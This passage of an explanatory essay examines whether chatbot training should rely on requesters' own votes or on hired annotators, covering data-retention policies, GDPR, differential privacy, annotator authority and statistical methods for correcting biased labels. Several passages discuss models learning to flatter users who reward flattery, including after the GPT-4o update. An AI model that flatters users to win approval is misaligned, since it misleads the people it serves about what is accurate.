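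According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?*, data sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. For business plans and the API, which lets other companies build on its models, OpenAI trains on the data only if the customer agrees. Consumers can opt out, but this covers only new conversations and, according to OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ*, doesn't delete existing chats.

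| Company | Training on consumers' chats | How long it keeps them | What feedback permits after an opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On by default | Opting out of training does not delete them | Training on the entire conversation |
| Anthropic | The user must choose | Five years if the user allows training, 30 days if not | Retention for five years, and possibly training |
| Google | While the "Keep activity" setting is on | 18 months by default, up to three years if a reviewer has read them, 72 hours if the setting is off | Human review and use of the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats, kept for up to three years |

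Anthropic announced that it keeps feedback for five years. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic's January 2026 privacy policy also allows the company to train on feedback and on chats flagged for safety review, even if the user has opted out.

At OpenAI and Google, pressing a feedback button partly overrides the user's earlier choice. Suppose the person with the sick brother has opted out of training at OpenAI. Twenty messages after the email, they ask for a soup recipe in the same conversation and press thumbs-up. OpenAI may now train on the whole conversation, including the part about the brother. At Google, human reviewers would also read the feedback, so strangers can still see a requester's own judgment. People who keep their opt-out and never press the button are missing from the sample, which adds to the skew among volunteers.

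### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person. Karnam and colleagues explain that Article 4(1) defines such information broadly enough to include names, demographic details and economic information. Article 9(1) gives special protection to data on health, ethnic origin, sexual orientation, and political and religious beliefs. Article 15 lets people obtain the data a company holds about them, which is how European participants got their ChatGPT histories. These histories list the answers each user has rated, so OpenAI stores ratings in a form it can trace back to the user.

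A company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. Google relies on its contract with the user to answer prompts. To train and improve its models, it relies on "legitimate interests", which allows a company to act without asking first if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. Google asks for consent only for certain features, such as Memory and the use of voice recordings. For ordinary chats, people in the EU can turn off the setting or use their right to object.

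Legitimate interests alone cannot justify using health information or other special categories of data. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits their use unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A developer who trains on chats must meet an exception or filter this data out, and filters can miss a lot of it, as WildChat shows.

The law also limits how much data a company may collect and what it may use it for. King and colleagues warn that the race for training data may lead companies to undermine these limits. Taking a day's chats along with one thumbs-up is hard to reconcile with collecting only what is necessary, although Google says the extra chats can help it understand the feedback.

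Deleting a chat doesn't always remove every copy. If a reviewer has read the chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, separately from the user's account. The GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous data, so users' rights over that copy may depend on whether the text still identifies them. People such as Priya and the brother have rights too, but they are unlikely to know that a company holds anything about them.

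### Hiding the vote with randomised response

A developer can protect votes by having the user's device flip some of them at random before sending them. This is called randomised response, and *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the standard formula for preference labels. The device sends the true vote with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

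and the opposite vote otherwise. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more flips and more privacy. At ε = 1, the device sends the true vote 73% of the time and flips it 27% of the time. Someone who sees a recorded vote for answer A, and had no idea beforehand, can be only 73% sure that the user chose A. This guarantee is a form of differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about one person's data from what a system releases.

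Suppose 57% of requesters prefer the explained answer, A, as in the spreadsheet example. After the flips, the share of recorded votes for A is

$$0.73 \times 0.57 + 0.27 \times 0.43 \approx 0.53$$

A's lead over an even split has shrunk from 7 percentage points to 3.2, or 0.46 of its original size. The developer knows the flip rate and can recover the original 57%, but it needs more votes to be equally sure of the result. As in Google's search experiments, the number of judgments needed is inversely proportional to the square of the signal, so the developer needs 1/0.46² ≈ 4.7 times as many.

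| ε | Votes flipped | Remaining signal | Votes needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 24% | 17 times |
| 1 | 27% | 46% | 4.7 times |
| 2 | 12% | 76% | 1.7 times |
| 4 | 2% | 96% | 1.1 times |

*Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) proves that when a developer sees only altered votes, a method based on randomised response comes close to the smallest possible error.

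Protecting privacy takes far more votes when one person votes many times, because an observer can combine that person's votes. If seven votes all reflect a taste for short answers, seven noisy records reveal that taste far better than one. To keep a total of ε = 1 for the person, the device would have to use ε = 1/7 for each vote, and the developer would need about 197 times as many votes as without noise. Keeping one vote per person and discarding the other six would require about 33 times as many. Seven votes is a realistic number, since Copilot Arena's users averaged about that many each. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) also reports that randomised response loses much of its usefulness when each user contributes many labels.

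Randomised response does not protect the prompt. In the email example, the developer would be unsure which draft the user preferred but would still know about the brother's treatment. The method works best when the prompt is harmless and the choice is sensitive, as with two answers to a general question about abortion.

### Protecting the prompt during training

Language models can memorise parts of their training data and later reveal them. Differentially private training reduces this risk for both the user's prompt and their vote. The usual method limits how far any one example can change the model and adds random noise to each training step, so the finished model would be much the same without that example.

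In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) add privacy protection only when training the reward model, then use its scores to train the chatbot. The chatbot can't reveal more about the labelled examples than the reward model does. If the developer uses other private prompts to train the chatbot, those need separate protection.

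Cho and Sun proved that privacy adds error beyond what comes from limited data. In tests with Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model, their method outperformed earlier private methods at every level of privacy they tried. That comparison doesn't show how much quality a developer would lose by switching from ordinary to private training. The labels also came from Anthropic's crowdworkers, not from people with private reasons for asking.

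Noise added during training doesn't hide the chats from the developer, who still holds the originals. Staff, contractors, hackers and courts could gain access to them. Federated learning avoids collecting them in one place. Each user's device trains a copy of the model on that user's data and sends back only the changes to the model, which the developer averages across many devices. Because these changes can reveal something about the data, developers often add noise to them too, which again reduces accuracy.

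Federated learning protects little if the chatbot runs on the company's servers, because the prompt has already gone there to get an answer. The full benefit requires a chatbot that runs on the user's device, which Mireshghallah and colleagues recommend. But a reward model with eight billion parameters, like the larger WildReward model, takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Most phones have less memory than that, and training needs still more. A smaller model would fit but would probably judge answers less well.

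Privacy protection also makes unusual needs the hardest to learn. If no single person's data can noticeably change the model, a need that only a few people share has little effect on it either. A private reward model could still learn that 40% of spreadsheet users want a short formula. It would be much less likely to learn what suits twenty people with the same rare illness, whose judgments an outsider would find hardest to replace.

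## Should the requester's own judgment outrank a third party's?

When a requester and a third party prefer different answers, the developer has to decide which label to train on. It could side with the requester on the grounds that requesters know best which answer serves them, or that the choice is theirs even when someone else knows better.

Knowing best doesn't always give someone the right to decide. A professional speechwriter may know better than a groom which joke will work at his wedding, but the groom still decides what he says. Drivers know best how fast they would like to go, but that doesn't entitle them to set the speed limit.

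Evidence that requesters reward flattery, or that outsiders guess their choices only moderately well, helps show whose judgment is more accurate. If accuracy were all that mattered, the developer should follow the more accurate judge. But an outsider who knows more has a reason only to advise the requester, not to overrule them, if the requester is entitled to decide.

### Three roles for an annotator

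Coyne similarly asks why a developer should change a model because a hired annotator preferred one answer. He distinguishes three possible reasons.

- **Extension.** Annotators stand in for the designers, as Coyne thinks InstructGPT's contractors did. A designer who disagrees with a label can simply overrule it.
- **Evidence.** A label tells the designers something they didn't know. It may concern a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether a joke is offensive. A designer who ignores good evidence is making a mistake.
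- **Authority.** Annotators have some right to settle the matter. When a club's members vote on where to hold their dinner, the organiser has a reason to book that restaurant even if it is a poor choice. The reason depends on who voted, not on whether they were correct.

Each role calls for different annotators and different checks.

| Role | Whom to choose | How to check them | What to do when they disagree |
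|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Compare their labels with the designers' | Treat it as noise and take the majority |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Measure how often they agree with one another | Usually take the majority |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Don't require agreement | Keep the percentages, since divided opinion is the fact being measured |
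| Authority | A random, representative sample | Don't require agreement | Find a fair rule, with majority vote as the usual starting point |

A third party's judgment can carry weight as both evidence and authority. A jury's verdict does, because jurors tend to find the truth and courts select them at random. But if a developer screens annotators for agreement with its designers, the annotators lose the independence that authority requires.

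Coyne finds that annotators' roles are unclear in practice. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to make sure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but these words leave unclear whether contractors should apply the company's standards, the community's or their own. He suggests that such instructions may partly explain why annotators often disagree. He also warns that a company can present its annotators as independent while keeping control, and so appear less responsible for the results than it is.

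### Why a lone annotator has no authority

Philosophers have proposed several sources of authority, including consent, fairness, usefulness in achieving some end, and democratic representation. Coyne argues that being hired by a company to label answers does not by itself give a person authority over others on any of these grounds.

He thinks a group of annotators could have authority only if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. He compares such a group to a small legislature.

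One objection is that people whom a company hires, instructs and pays can't have authority over it. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies that supervise those same governments. The comparison works only if the company doesn't interfere after setting up the process. A developer that can replace its annotators or rewrite their instructions whenever it dislikes the results has not given up much control.

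### Where the requester fits

Coyne writes about annotators, so applying his roles to requesters goes beyond his argument. The extension role fits requesters badly because they don't know the designers' policies, and because a developer that kept only the requesters who agreed with its designers would discard what makes their labels useful.

A requester's label is strong evidence of whether the answer met that person's needs but much weaker evidence of whether its statements are true. Better evidence can outweigh the label, such as a programmer later deleting code they had accepted.

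A single requester represents nobody else, so under Coyne's conditions they have no authority over the chatbot as a whole, and neither does a lone annotator. But people don't have to represent anyone to make decisions about their own lives. In the spreadsheet example, an expert who votes for the short formula is entitled to receive it, but not to impose it on novices. If the developer trains a shared reward model on that vote, it also affects what novices receive, so for that purpose it is only one piece of evidence about what people who send this prompt want.

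The argument from entitlement is therefore a better reason to give users settings and personalised models than to train a shared model on their votes. A representative group of requesters could have Coyne's kind of authority if the developer agreed to be bound by their decisions, but the small, self-selected group that clicks thumbs buttons would not.

A person entitled to decide is also entitled to change their mind. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that methods such as RLHF fix the training signal when developers collect it, while users continue to change. Users can later reverse a setting, but they can't withdraw a preference label from a model that has already learned from it.

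### The case for the requester

Requesters' clearest advantage is that they know their own aims, as the spreadsheet example showed. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk and colleagues, 2023) argues that users' feedback may predict intent better than crowdworkers' feedback because the same person sets the task and rates the result, but the paper did not test this.

Kirk and colleagues also argue that users gain autonomy, the ability to direct their own lives, if they can adapt a chatbot to their own goals and values. Companies and crowdworkers then no longer decide for everyone what a good answer is. They add that this holds only if nobody pressures users and enough protections govern how companies collect their data. Rating answers is also unpaid work that can profit the company, and minority groups may have to do more of it before the chatbot suits them.

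This view appeals partly because people dislike paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own good. In *Individual preferences and social justice*, de Vita gives the example of Sigmund Freud, who refused strong painkillers during his final illness because he wanted to think clearly. An outsider concerned only with reducing pain would have chosen differently, and many people would say that the outsider had no right to choose for him.

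Requesters also live with the consequences of the answer, so they have a reason to judge it carefully. It seems unfair for someone who risks nothing to decide for the person who sends the email or takes the medicine. But requesters can judge the consequences only if they know them when they vote. Programmers in Copilot Arena typically voted within seconds, but bad medical advice may take weeks to show its effects.

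### The case against

People sometimes prefer things that harm them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives several reasons: they may not know the effects, be addicted, care too much about the near future, or want to hurt themselves. Ignorance weakens the claim that requesters know better than a third party, but it does less to weaken the claim that they are entitled to decide. We usually warn adults who are about to make an uninformed choice about their own affairs, and then let them make it.

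Preferences also adapt to what people are used to. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities may become reconciled to having little. Chatbots can have a similar effect. According to *Personalisation within bounds*, people rate only the answers they have seen, so a model that learns from those ratings may show them a narrower and narrower range of answers. A preference created by the product is poor evidence of what someone needs, and following it does less to respect their independence. But hired annotators can be influenced in the same way, since many spend their working days reading chatbot answers.

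Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that a system that tries to satisfy a person's current preferences may manipulate those preferences. To prevent this, developers would have to distinguish acceptable changes in what people value from unacceptable ones, and it isn't obvious how.

An answer can affect people who took no part in the conversation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses whether developers should consider only the user or also the preferences, goals and well-being of others. Effects on others limit what a requester is entitled to decide, however well the requester understands their own needs.

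### What would an informed requester want?

A developer might try to respect requesters while correcting their mistakes, by training on what the requesters would prefer if they knew more. Philosophers and economists have used such informed preferences to define what is good for a person.

In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what they would want now if they could accurately foresee and fully imagine the consequences of every option. He insisted on "now" because a choice can change what a person wants. Someone may end up content with a much worse life than they could have had, so a lack of regret doesn't prove that the choice was good. OpenAI's promise, after the GPT-4o update, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction has the same problem, because users who have grown used to flattery may be satisfied with it.

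In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi distinguishes a person's actual preferences from their informed preferences, which they would have if they knew and made full use of all the relevant information. His example is Ron, who has pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron wants medicine B, which doesn't work on his type of pneumonia. Harsanyi concludes that Ron's informed preference is for A. The standard is still Ron's own, since it depends on what Ron would want if he knew the facts.

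The philosopher Peter Railton adds a step by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want, since the two may differ so much that they need different things. A fully informed version of the spreadsheet novice would know every formula and might want the short answer, but would presumably want the actual novice to want the explained one. Philosophers still dispute this account, as Zhuang (2025) does in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*.

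All three accounts leave open who works out what the informed person would choose. Harsanyi concedes that nobody can observe informed preferences directly. De Vita objects that a policymaker can start from the outcome they favour and then claim that it matches people's "true" preferences, which brings back the paternalism Harsanyi wanted to avoid. A developer that replaced Ron's vote with an estimate of his informed vote would have to get the estimate from an annotator, an LLM judge or its own staff. Some learning methods try to remove people's cognitive biases from the data, which *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes as a possible attempt to recover informed preferences. But researchers still have to decide what counts as a bias.

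Harsanyi's discussion of drug addiction suggests a better test. He argues that we can learn a drug user's true interests only by finding out the user's own considered judgment, which may show in whether they seek help to quit. A developer could similarly show Ron the error that a doctor found and ask him to vote again. If he now chose the answer that recommends A, nobody would have to guess what he would choose once informed. However, this is slow, and whoever selects the facts can steer the choice. A short correction also can't make someone fully imagine the consequences, as Sidgwick required.

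Gabriel points out that even rational, well-informed people can want to harm themselves or others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that when someone's values drift, or adapt to an addictive environment, the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. In such cases, we can't decide which preferences to follow by asking which are better informed.

### Limits on individual preference

Gabriel compares six things an AI system could follow: instructions, intentions, preferences revealed by behaviour, informed preferences, a person's interests, and moral values. Users' votes are closest to revealed preferences. He favours principles based on values because they can combine the user's direction with fixed limits. One example is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people act as they wish unless they harm someone else.

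*Personalisation within bounds* defends user choice within a system of three tiers:

1. The company that provides the model blocks content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of violence.
2. That company, or one that builds an application on the model, adds rules of its own, such as presenting several views on contested topics.
3. The user decides everything else.

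No tier can override the one above it. A user could have a sarcastic chatbot, for example, but not a racist one. The second tier gives companies wide discretion, though, so how much users can decide depends on how much companies restrict. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that too many restrictions would remove much of the benefit of personalisation.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether annotators' labels are preferences. An annotator who compares two answers for helpfulness and truthfulness is usually judging how well each meets those standards, not reporting which one they would want as a user. So when a requester and an annotator choose different answers, they may have been judging different things.

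For general-purpose chatbots, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what people want, leaves hard choices to them, and avoids manipulating them. It may dissuade them from acting in anger and may refuse to harm others. Learning how to assist is then separate from learning what each user prefers, so outsiders can help with it without guessing a stranger's preferences. The proposal doesn't settle who defines a good assistant, which the researchers think society must decide collectively. Outsiders also can't always tell whether an assistant met the standard, since only the requester may know whether it respected their values.

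### The tone of an email

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write to their landlord about a broken boiler and prefers the blunt draft to the polite one. A third party who has managed rental property may correctly predict that the polite draft would get the boiler repaired sooner. In that case the third party is the better judge of which draft will work, but the email is still the requester's, so the chatbot can mention that the blunt draft may delay the repair and let them choose.

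*Personalisation within bounds* would leave tone to the user because tone creates few risks. Coyne gives style mainly to the designers, arguing that no tone is objectively correct and that the company owns the product. His example, however, is the chatbot's own tone. A company has a reasonable claim to decide how its product addresses customers, but a much weaker claim over how those customers write to their landlords. An employer that provides the chatbot has a stronger claim over the messages its staff write with it, since abusive ones can damage its business.

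### A wrong medical belief

Suppose Ron asks a chatbot which medicine to take and says he prefers B. One answer agrees with him, and the other explains why B won't work and recommends A. Ron votes for the first.

Coyne treats a question about medication as one to settle with factual evidence, so the label should come from people with medical knowledge, which a hired annotator may lack. Ron's vote counts for little here.

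Ron still has the right to decide about his treatment, including the right to refuse A. He needs accurate information to make that decision, so the argument from autonomy favours rewarding the answer that corrects him over the one that agrees with him. He is a good judge of other aspects of the answer, though. If two answers both explain correctly why B won't work, his preference shows which explanation he could follow and was willing to read.

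The case changes if the patient has no false belief. Someone may understand that a medicine works and refuse it because it clouds their thinking, as Freud did. A doctor who marked down every answer that respected this refusal would be replacing the patient's priorities with their own.

### A request that harms someone else

Suppose someone asks for ten fake reviews that accuse a former business partner's café of causing food poisoning. One answer supplies them, and the other refuses but offers to help write an honest complaint. The requester prefers the fake reviews and knows better than anyone that they serve the purpose.

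Knowing this does not entitle the requester to the reviews, because the café owner would bear the harm. Mill's principle rules them out, and a good assistant, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it, might refuse to write them. De Vita reports that Harsanyi, who normally judges what is good for a person by that person's own preferences, also excludes malicious preferences when he adds up people's interests.

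A hired annotator doesn't automatically protect the café owner. An InstructGPT contractor who followed OpenAI's instruction to put helpfulness first might have chosen the fake reviews. The reason to overrule the requester is the owner's claim not to be harmed, and an annotator's label is at most evidence about that harm. Coyne recommends a wide range of annotators for such questions because people in the affected position can often anticipate harms that others miss.

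An honest bad review would also cost the owner money, but most people would say a customer is entitled to write one. The harm principle therefore requires a view of which harms count. If every effect on another person counted, requesters could decide very little, since even the email about the boiler affects the landlord. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, Coyne allows either the designers or a representative panel to decide, but favours the panel for decisions with a large effect on the public.

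## How can labels from requesters and hired annotators be combined?

A developer can use more than one kind of judge. It can pay people to judge answers to their own prompts, give outsiders some of the context they lack, ask each group only about what it judges well, or train on users' approval while limiting how much that approval influences the model. It can also use a small set of requesters' labels to correct a large set of outsiders' labels.

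### Paying people to judge their own prompts

Chouldechova and Mease paid assessors to judge results for queries from their own search histories, and PRISM's participants rated answers to prompts they wrote during the study. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes how researchers built the larger Community Alignment dataset with 3,603 participants in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants judged answers to prompts the researchers had chosen, then wrote their own prompts and judged the answers to those. The researchers instructed them to rely only on their personal opinions.

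These participants knew what they meant, but the study removed much of what makes a requester's label valuable. The researchers asked them to discuss something related to their values and to leave out identifying information. Like other paid prompt writers, they had no use for the answers.

Companies can avoid both problems by learning from their own staff at work. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) collected 125,528 sessions in which the company's senior software engineers used a coding assistant for their daily tasks. A language model read each reply and recorded whether the engineer approved of the assistant's previous step, objected to it or did neither. It separately recorded whether the engineer's judgment was fair, because people sometimes reject work that followed their instructions. Excluding opening requests, engineers objected in 20.0% of their replies and approved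 in 3.5%.

The team then trained a model to make approved steps more likely and rejected steps less likely, and to imitate the rest. The model solved 59.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, compared with 54.2% for a model that imitated every step. On an internal benchmark, the two models scored 28.1% and 14.8%. Simply leaving the rejected steps out of the imitation lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, so the work that engineers criticised evidently still contained a good deal worth learning.

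The engineers did no extra labelling, so the feedback cost little, but it covers only software work at one company. The Qwen Team did not compare it with hired raters' labels.

### Giving outsiders the requester's context

Requesters could add a short statement of purpose to their prompts, which would help outsiders judge the answers. In the spreadsheet example, an outsider's label is right 57% of the time. Suppose 70% of requesters added a line that revealed their experience, such as "I've never used a formula". Outsiders would be right 85% of the time on those prompts and 57% on the others, or 77% overall. This assumes requesters know which details matter. Someone whose office runs an old version of the program may not think to say so.

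Malaviya and colleagues gave raters about nine invented follow-up questions and answers with each prompt. Raters checked both chatbot answers against every item before choosing the better one. When 251 people reviewed a sample of this context, they found about 76% of the questions important, so raters probably spent some effort on details that didn't matter.

Agreement between judges was highest, at 77% to 83%, when one answer satisfied more of the items than the other, compared with 64% to 73% without context. Malaviya and colleagues present these as figures for human raters, but the starting figures are identical to those for their LLM judges, so the result may apply to the models instead.

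Reading a requester's real context takes up raters' time. The requester also has to write that context or let the developer take it from stored conversations, and strangers then see more of the requester's life.

### Asking each judge a different question

A developer can also ask different people to judge different qualities of an answer. Requesters would judge whether it suits them and is useful, experts whether it is accurate, and people who might be affected whether it could harm others. Coyne proposes a similar split. In the spreadsheet example, the novice would say whether the steps were easy to follow, and someone who knows spreadsheets would check whether the formula handles stray spaces.

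This works only if each judge ignores the other questions, so the instructions have to be explicit. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on models that handle images and text, tells raters to score helpfulness from 0 to 3 without considering safety. A bare refusal scores 0 even when refusing is right, because a separate label covers safety. Itzhak and colleagues similarly told their graduate students to judge which answer better served the person described, not which was correct.

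Expert labels are expensive. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares two ways of judging professional work, the data company Snorkel AI typically paid annotators $100 to $150 an hour. At six comparisons an hour, each label would cost about $17 to $25. A developer therefore has good reason to save experts for answers where mistakes are likely or serious.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) directly tests adding expertise to a user's judgment. The researchers trained a system to write requirements documents, once with rewards from a non-expert user alone and once with an expert evaluator's reward added. The combination scored higher in all 12 reported comparisons, by 0.005 to 0.047 on a scale where most scores were between 0.5 and 0.7. Part of this gain was expected, because the expert's reward and the test both measured how well the document matched the intended product.

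Even when the judges answer different questions, their answers can conflict. The developer still has to decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to ease of reading, and may need a firm rule for harm.

### Limiting the weight of users' approval

In Meta's heart experiment, Han and colleagues trained for helpfulness, safety and hearts on separate sets of prompts and varied only the weight given to hearts. Removing examples in which users seemed to punish justified refusals helped only marginally, so they relied on the safety reward model to counteract the bias against such refusals.

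Han and colleagues considered the moderate weight a healthy balance between hearts and helpfulness, but even the model trained with that weight asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the one trained without hearts. Meta did not train a model on hearts alone, so the experiment can't show what adding annotators' labels to hearts would change.

A small weight on approval also doesn't limit how much approval can add to the total score. Suppose an answer's total score is its accuracy score plus 0.3 times its approval score. If a flattering answer is 1 point less accurate than a frank one and 3 points more popular, approval adds only 0.9 points, so the frank answer scores 0.1 higher. If training then finds a more flattering answer that is also 1 point less accurate but 5 points more popular, approval adds 1.5 points and the flattering answer scores higher.

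The developer could instead cap the advantage from approval at 0.8 points, so the frank answer would win however popular the other became. But the model would then get no credit for real improvements beyond the cap. Han and colleagues suggest that future work could instead reward hearts only when an answer already scores high on helpfulness.

### Correcting outsiders' labels with a few from requesters

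Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many cheap labels with a few trusted ones. The cheap labels give a precise estimate that may be biased, and the trusted labels provide an estimate of the bias.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often requesters prefer model A to model B. Outsiders judge 10,000 prompts and choose A on 64% of them. On another 500 prompts, drawn at random from the same source, both outsiders and the original requesters judge the answers. Outsiders choose A on 63% of these and requesters on 55%, so outsiders overstate A's share by 8 percentage points. The corrected estimate is

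$$64\% - (63\% - 55\%) = 56\%$$

The requesters' own labels gave 55%. The correction adds one point because the outsiders preferred A slightly more often on the 10,000 prompts than on the 500, which suggests the 500 were a little unfavourable to A.

The precision of the estimate depends on how often the two groups disagree. Score each of the 500 prompts +1 if only the outsider chose A, −1 if only the requester did, and 0 if they agreed. The average score is the gap between the groups, g = 0.08. If d is the share of prompts on which they disagree, the variance of the scores is d − g². The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true value, is then

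$$\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{10{,}000} + \frac{d - g^2}{500}}$$

An estimate from the 500 requester labels alone would have a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45/500), or about 2.2 percentage points. If the groups disagree on 12% of prompts, adding the outsiders' labels lowers this to about 1.6 points. If they disagree on 30%, adding the labels raises it to about 2.5 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the outsiders. The break-even disagreement rate in this example is about 24%.

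The size of the gap matters much less, because the method subtracts it. Outsiders overstate A's share by 8 points in both cases. When they disagree with requesters on 12% of prompts, they wrongly choose A on 10% and B on 2%. When they disagree on 30%, they wrongly choose A on 19% and B on 11%.

### Giving outsiders' labels less weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight, λ, to the method. In the example the estimate becomes

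$$55\% + \lambda \times (64\% - 63\%)$$

A weight of 0 leaves out the outsiders' 10,000 labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight is larger when outsiders' choices track requesters' choices more closely. The table shows its effect in the example if outsiders overstate A's share by 8 points in every case. The last column gives the number of requester labels that would achieve the same precision on their own.

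| Disagreement | Standard error at full weight | Best weight | Standard error at best weight | Equivalent requester labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.6 points | 0.75 | 1.5 points | 1,130 |
| 20% | 2.0 points | 0.59 | 1.8 points | 760 |
| 30% | 2.5 points | 0.38 | 2.1 points | 580 |

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch* that the weighted method is guaranteed to improve on using the trusted labels alone only for large samples, because the developer has to estimate the best weight from the same few trusted labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues, who proposed the method, had written that it always improves on them. For data that follow a bell curve, it helps only if the correlation between cheap and trusted labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of trusted labels. This threshold is about 0.04 for 500 labels and 0.24 for 20. In the example, the correlation is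 0.39 at 30% disagreement, so 500 labels are more than enough.

Mani and colleagues also found that using the same labels to choose the weight and compute the estimate can make the margin of error too small. To avoid this, the developer can split the labels in half, choose the weight on one half and compute the estimate on the other, then swap the halves and average the two results.

### When outsiders' labels repay their cost

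Outsiders' labels are worth buying for this purpose only if they cost less than the requester labels they replace. If the developer in the example buys 2,000 outsiders' labels, they replace about 440 requester labels when disagreement is 12% and about 70 when it is 30%. Each outsider's label must then cost less than about 22% of the price of a requester's label at 12% disagreement, and less than about 3% at 30%. Buying all 10,000 raises the savings only to about 630 and 80 requester labels, because the 500 shared prompts limit the precision once the outsiders' share is known precisely.

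Real disagreement rates are often too high for hired labels to be worthwhile in this way. The experts who checked Chatbot Arena's votes disagreed with voters on 17% to 27% of comparisons. An LLM judge is much cheaper but may disagree more. According to *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched Arena voters' choices in 68.34% of 39,716 comparisons without ties, a disagreement rate of about 32%. If the judge and the voters each chose either answer about half the time, the correlation between their choices would be about 0.37. Even unlimited labels from this judge would then add only as much precision as 15% more votes. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict when the judge and the voter would agree, which could help a developer use the judge only where it is reliable.

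A team can measure disagreement on its own prompts as follows:

1. Draw a few hundred recent prompts at random and ask the people who sent them to compare two answers while they still need one.
2. Have hired annotators judge the same pairs under their usual instructions, without seeing the requesters' choices.
3. Calculate the disagreement rate separately for different kinds of request, such as factual questions, code and personal advice. With 200 prompts of one kind and a rate of 30%, the 95% margin is about 6 percentage points.
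4. Use outsiders' labels where disagreement is low, and spend the budget for requesters where it is high.
5. Repeat the test when the models or the instructions change.

Asking some requesters twice would help the team interpret the result. In the small test described earlier, people changed their choice in 32% of pairs after three days, so requesters' own inconsistency can largely explain a disagreement rate near 30%.

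The random draw in step 1 is essential because labels from people who chose to click a button would correct the outsiders' labels toward the views of those volunteers. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions of the method also assume that earlier results don't affect which comparisons people see next, and it extends the method to rankings in which they do.

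A developer can learn little from very small samples. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared three pairs of models on 414 to 494 Arena votes each, and used only a tenth of the votes, fewer than 50 per pair, to correct an LLM judge. Fifty votes alone have a standard error of about 7 points.

### Carrying the correction into training

The same idea can correct for biased labels when training a chatbot. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adapts direct preference optimization, which trains a model by reducing its loss, a measure of how badly it fits the labels. The adapted version calculates the loss on all the cheap labels, then subtracts the difference between the loss with cheap labels and the loss with trusted labels on the examples that have both. If the answers in the two sets came from different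 models, the method reweights the examples to compensate.

To test this, the researchers flipped 40% of a set of preference labels at random to imitate a poor judge, then restored the true label for a fifth of the examples. In one task, writing positive film reviews, GPT-4o-mini supplied the "human" labels. A model trained on the uncorrected mixture wrote a more positive review than the starting model 83.9% of the time. That share rose to 93.3% with the corrected method and 96.1% with training on all the true labels.

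Xia and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the corrected model can fall short of the best one. Part of that limit grows with the square root of the ratio of the disagreement rate to the number of trusted labels, so if disagreement rises from 12% to 30%, a developer needs 2.5 times as many requester labels to keep that part the same. For image generators, *DeDPO* (2026) reports that a similar correction performed as well as or better than training on human labels alone.

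Random flips are easier to correct than the mistakes of outsiders who lack context. If 85% of labels favour the better answer, flipping 40% of them at random leaves 57% in its favour, so it keeps a majority. In the spreadsheet example, requesters' labels could correct the explained answer's share from 85% to 57%, but that correction alone would not give the experts their formula.
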